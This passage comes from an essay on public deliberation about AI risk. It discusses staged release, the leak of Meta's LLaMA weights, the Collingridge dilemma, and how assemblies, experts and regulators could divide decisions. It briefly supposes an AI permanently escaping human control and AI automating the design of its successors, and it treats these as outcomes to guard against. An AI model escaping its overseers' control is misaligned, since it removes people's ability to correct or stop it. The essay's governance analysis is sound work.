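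Staged release, which Seger and colleagues discuss, follows similar advice. A developer releases a weaker version and watches how people use it before deciding whether to release a stronger one. Some steps can't be staged this way. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, the numbers needed to run it. Someone leaked them a week later, and neither Meta nor a parliament could recall the copies.

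The dilemma makes it unwise to ask the public now for detailed rules about the effects of superintelligence. It leaves several questions that people can answer without foreseeing those effects:

- Which steps should nobody take while they are irreversible?
- What must a company prove before it takes a risky step, and to whom?
- How large a chance of catastrophe is acceptable in return for earlier benefits?
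- Who may stop a project, and how quickly?

Collingridge's late stage also requires that people still be able to regret their choice. If AI escaped human control for good, there would be no late stage. To prevent such a loss of control, people would have to set limits while the evidence was still uncertain, so the public can't wait for the experts to agree.

### Who should decide what

Several of these authors could accept a division of labour in which the public chooses the aims and the level of risk, specialists estimate the dangers and design the tests, and accountable officials write and enforce the rules. An assembly might decide, for example, that no company may let AI fully automate the design of its successors until outsiders can verify that people would keep control. Engineers would work out how to verify this, and a regulator would issue or refuse licences.

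Seger and colleagues describe a process in which people chosen by lot hear from experts but decide on the recommendations themselves. Zimmermann doesn't want to turn everyone into an AI expert, but she would watch for companies that present political choices as technical ones.

Lafont would reject the arrangement if the assembly's choice became law without a wider public debate. Himmelreich would reject the assembly as an extra layer and improve the regulator instead. Landemore accepts Protagoras's distinction but would let the public do some of the specialists' work as well as choose the aims, because she thinks ordinary citizens with time to deliberate can also judge complex and technical questions.
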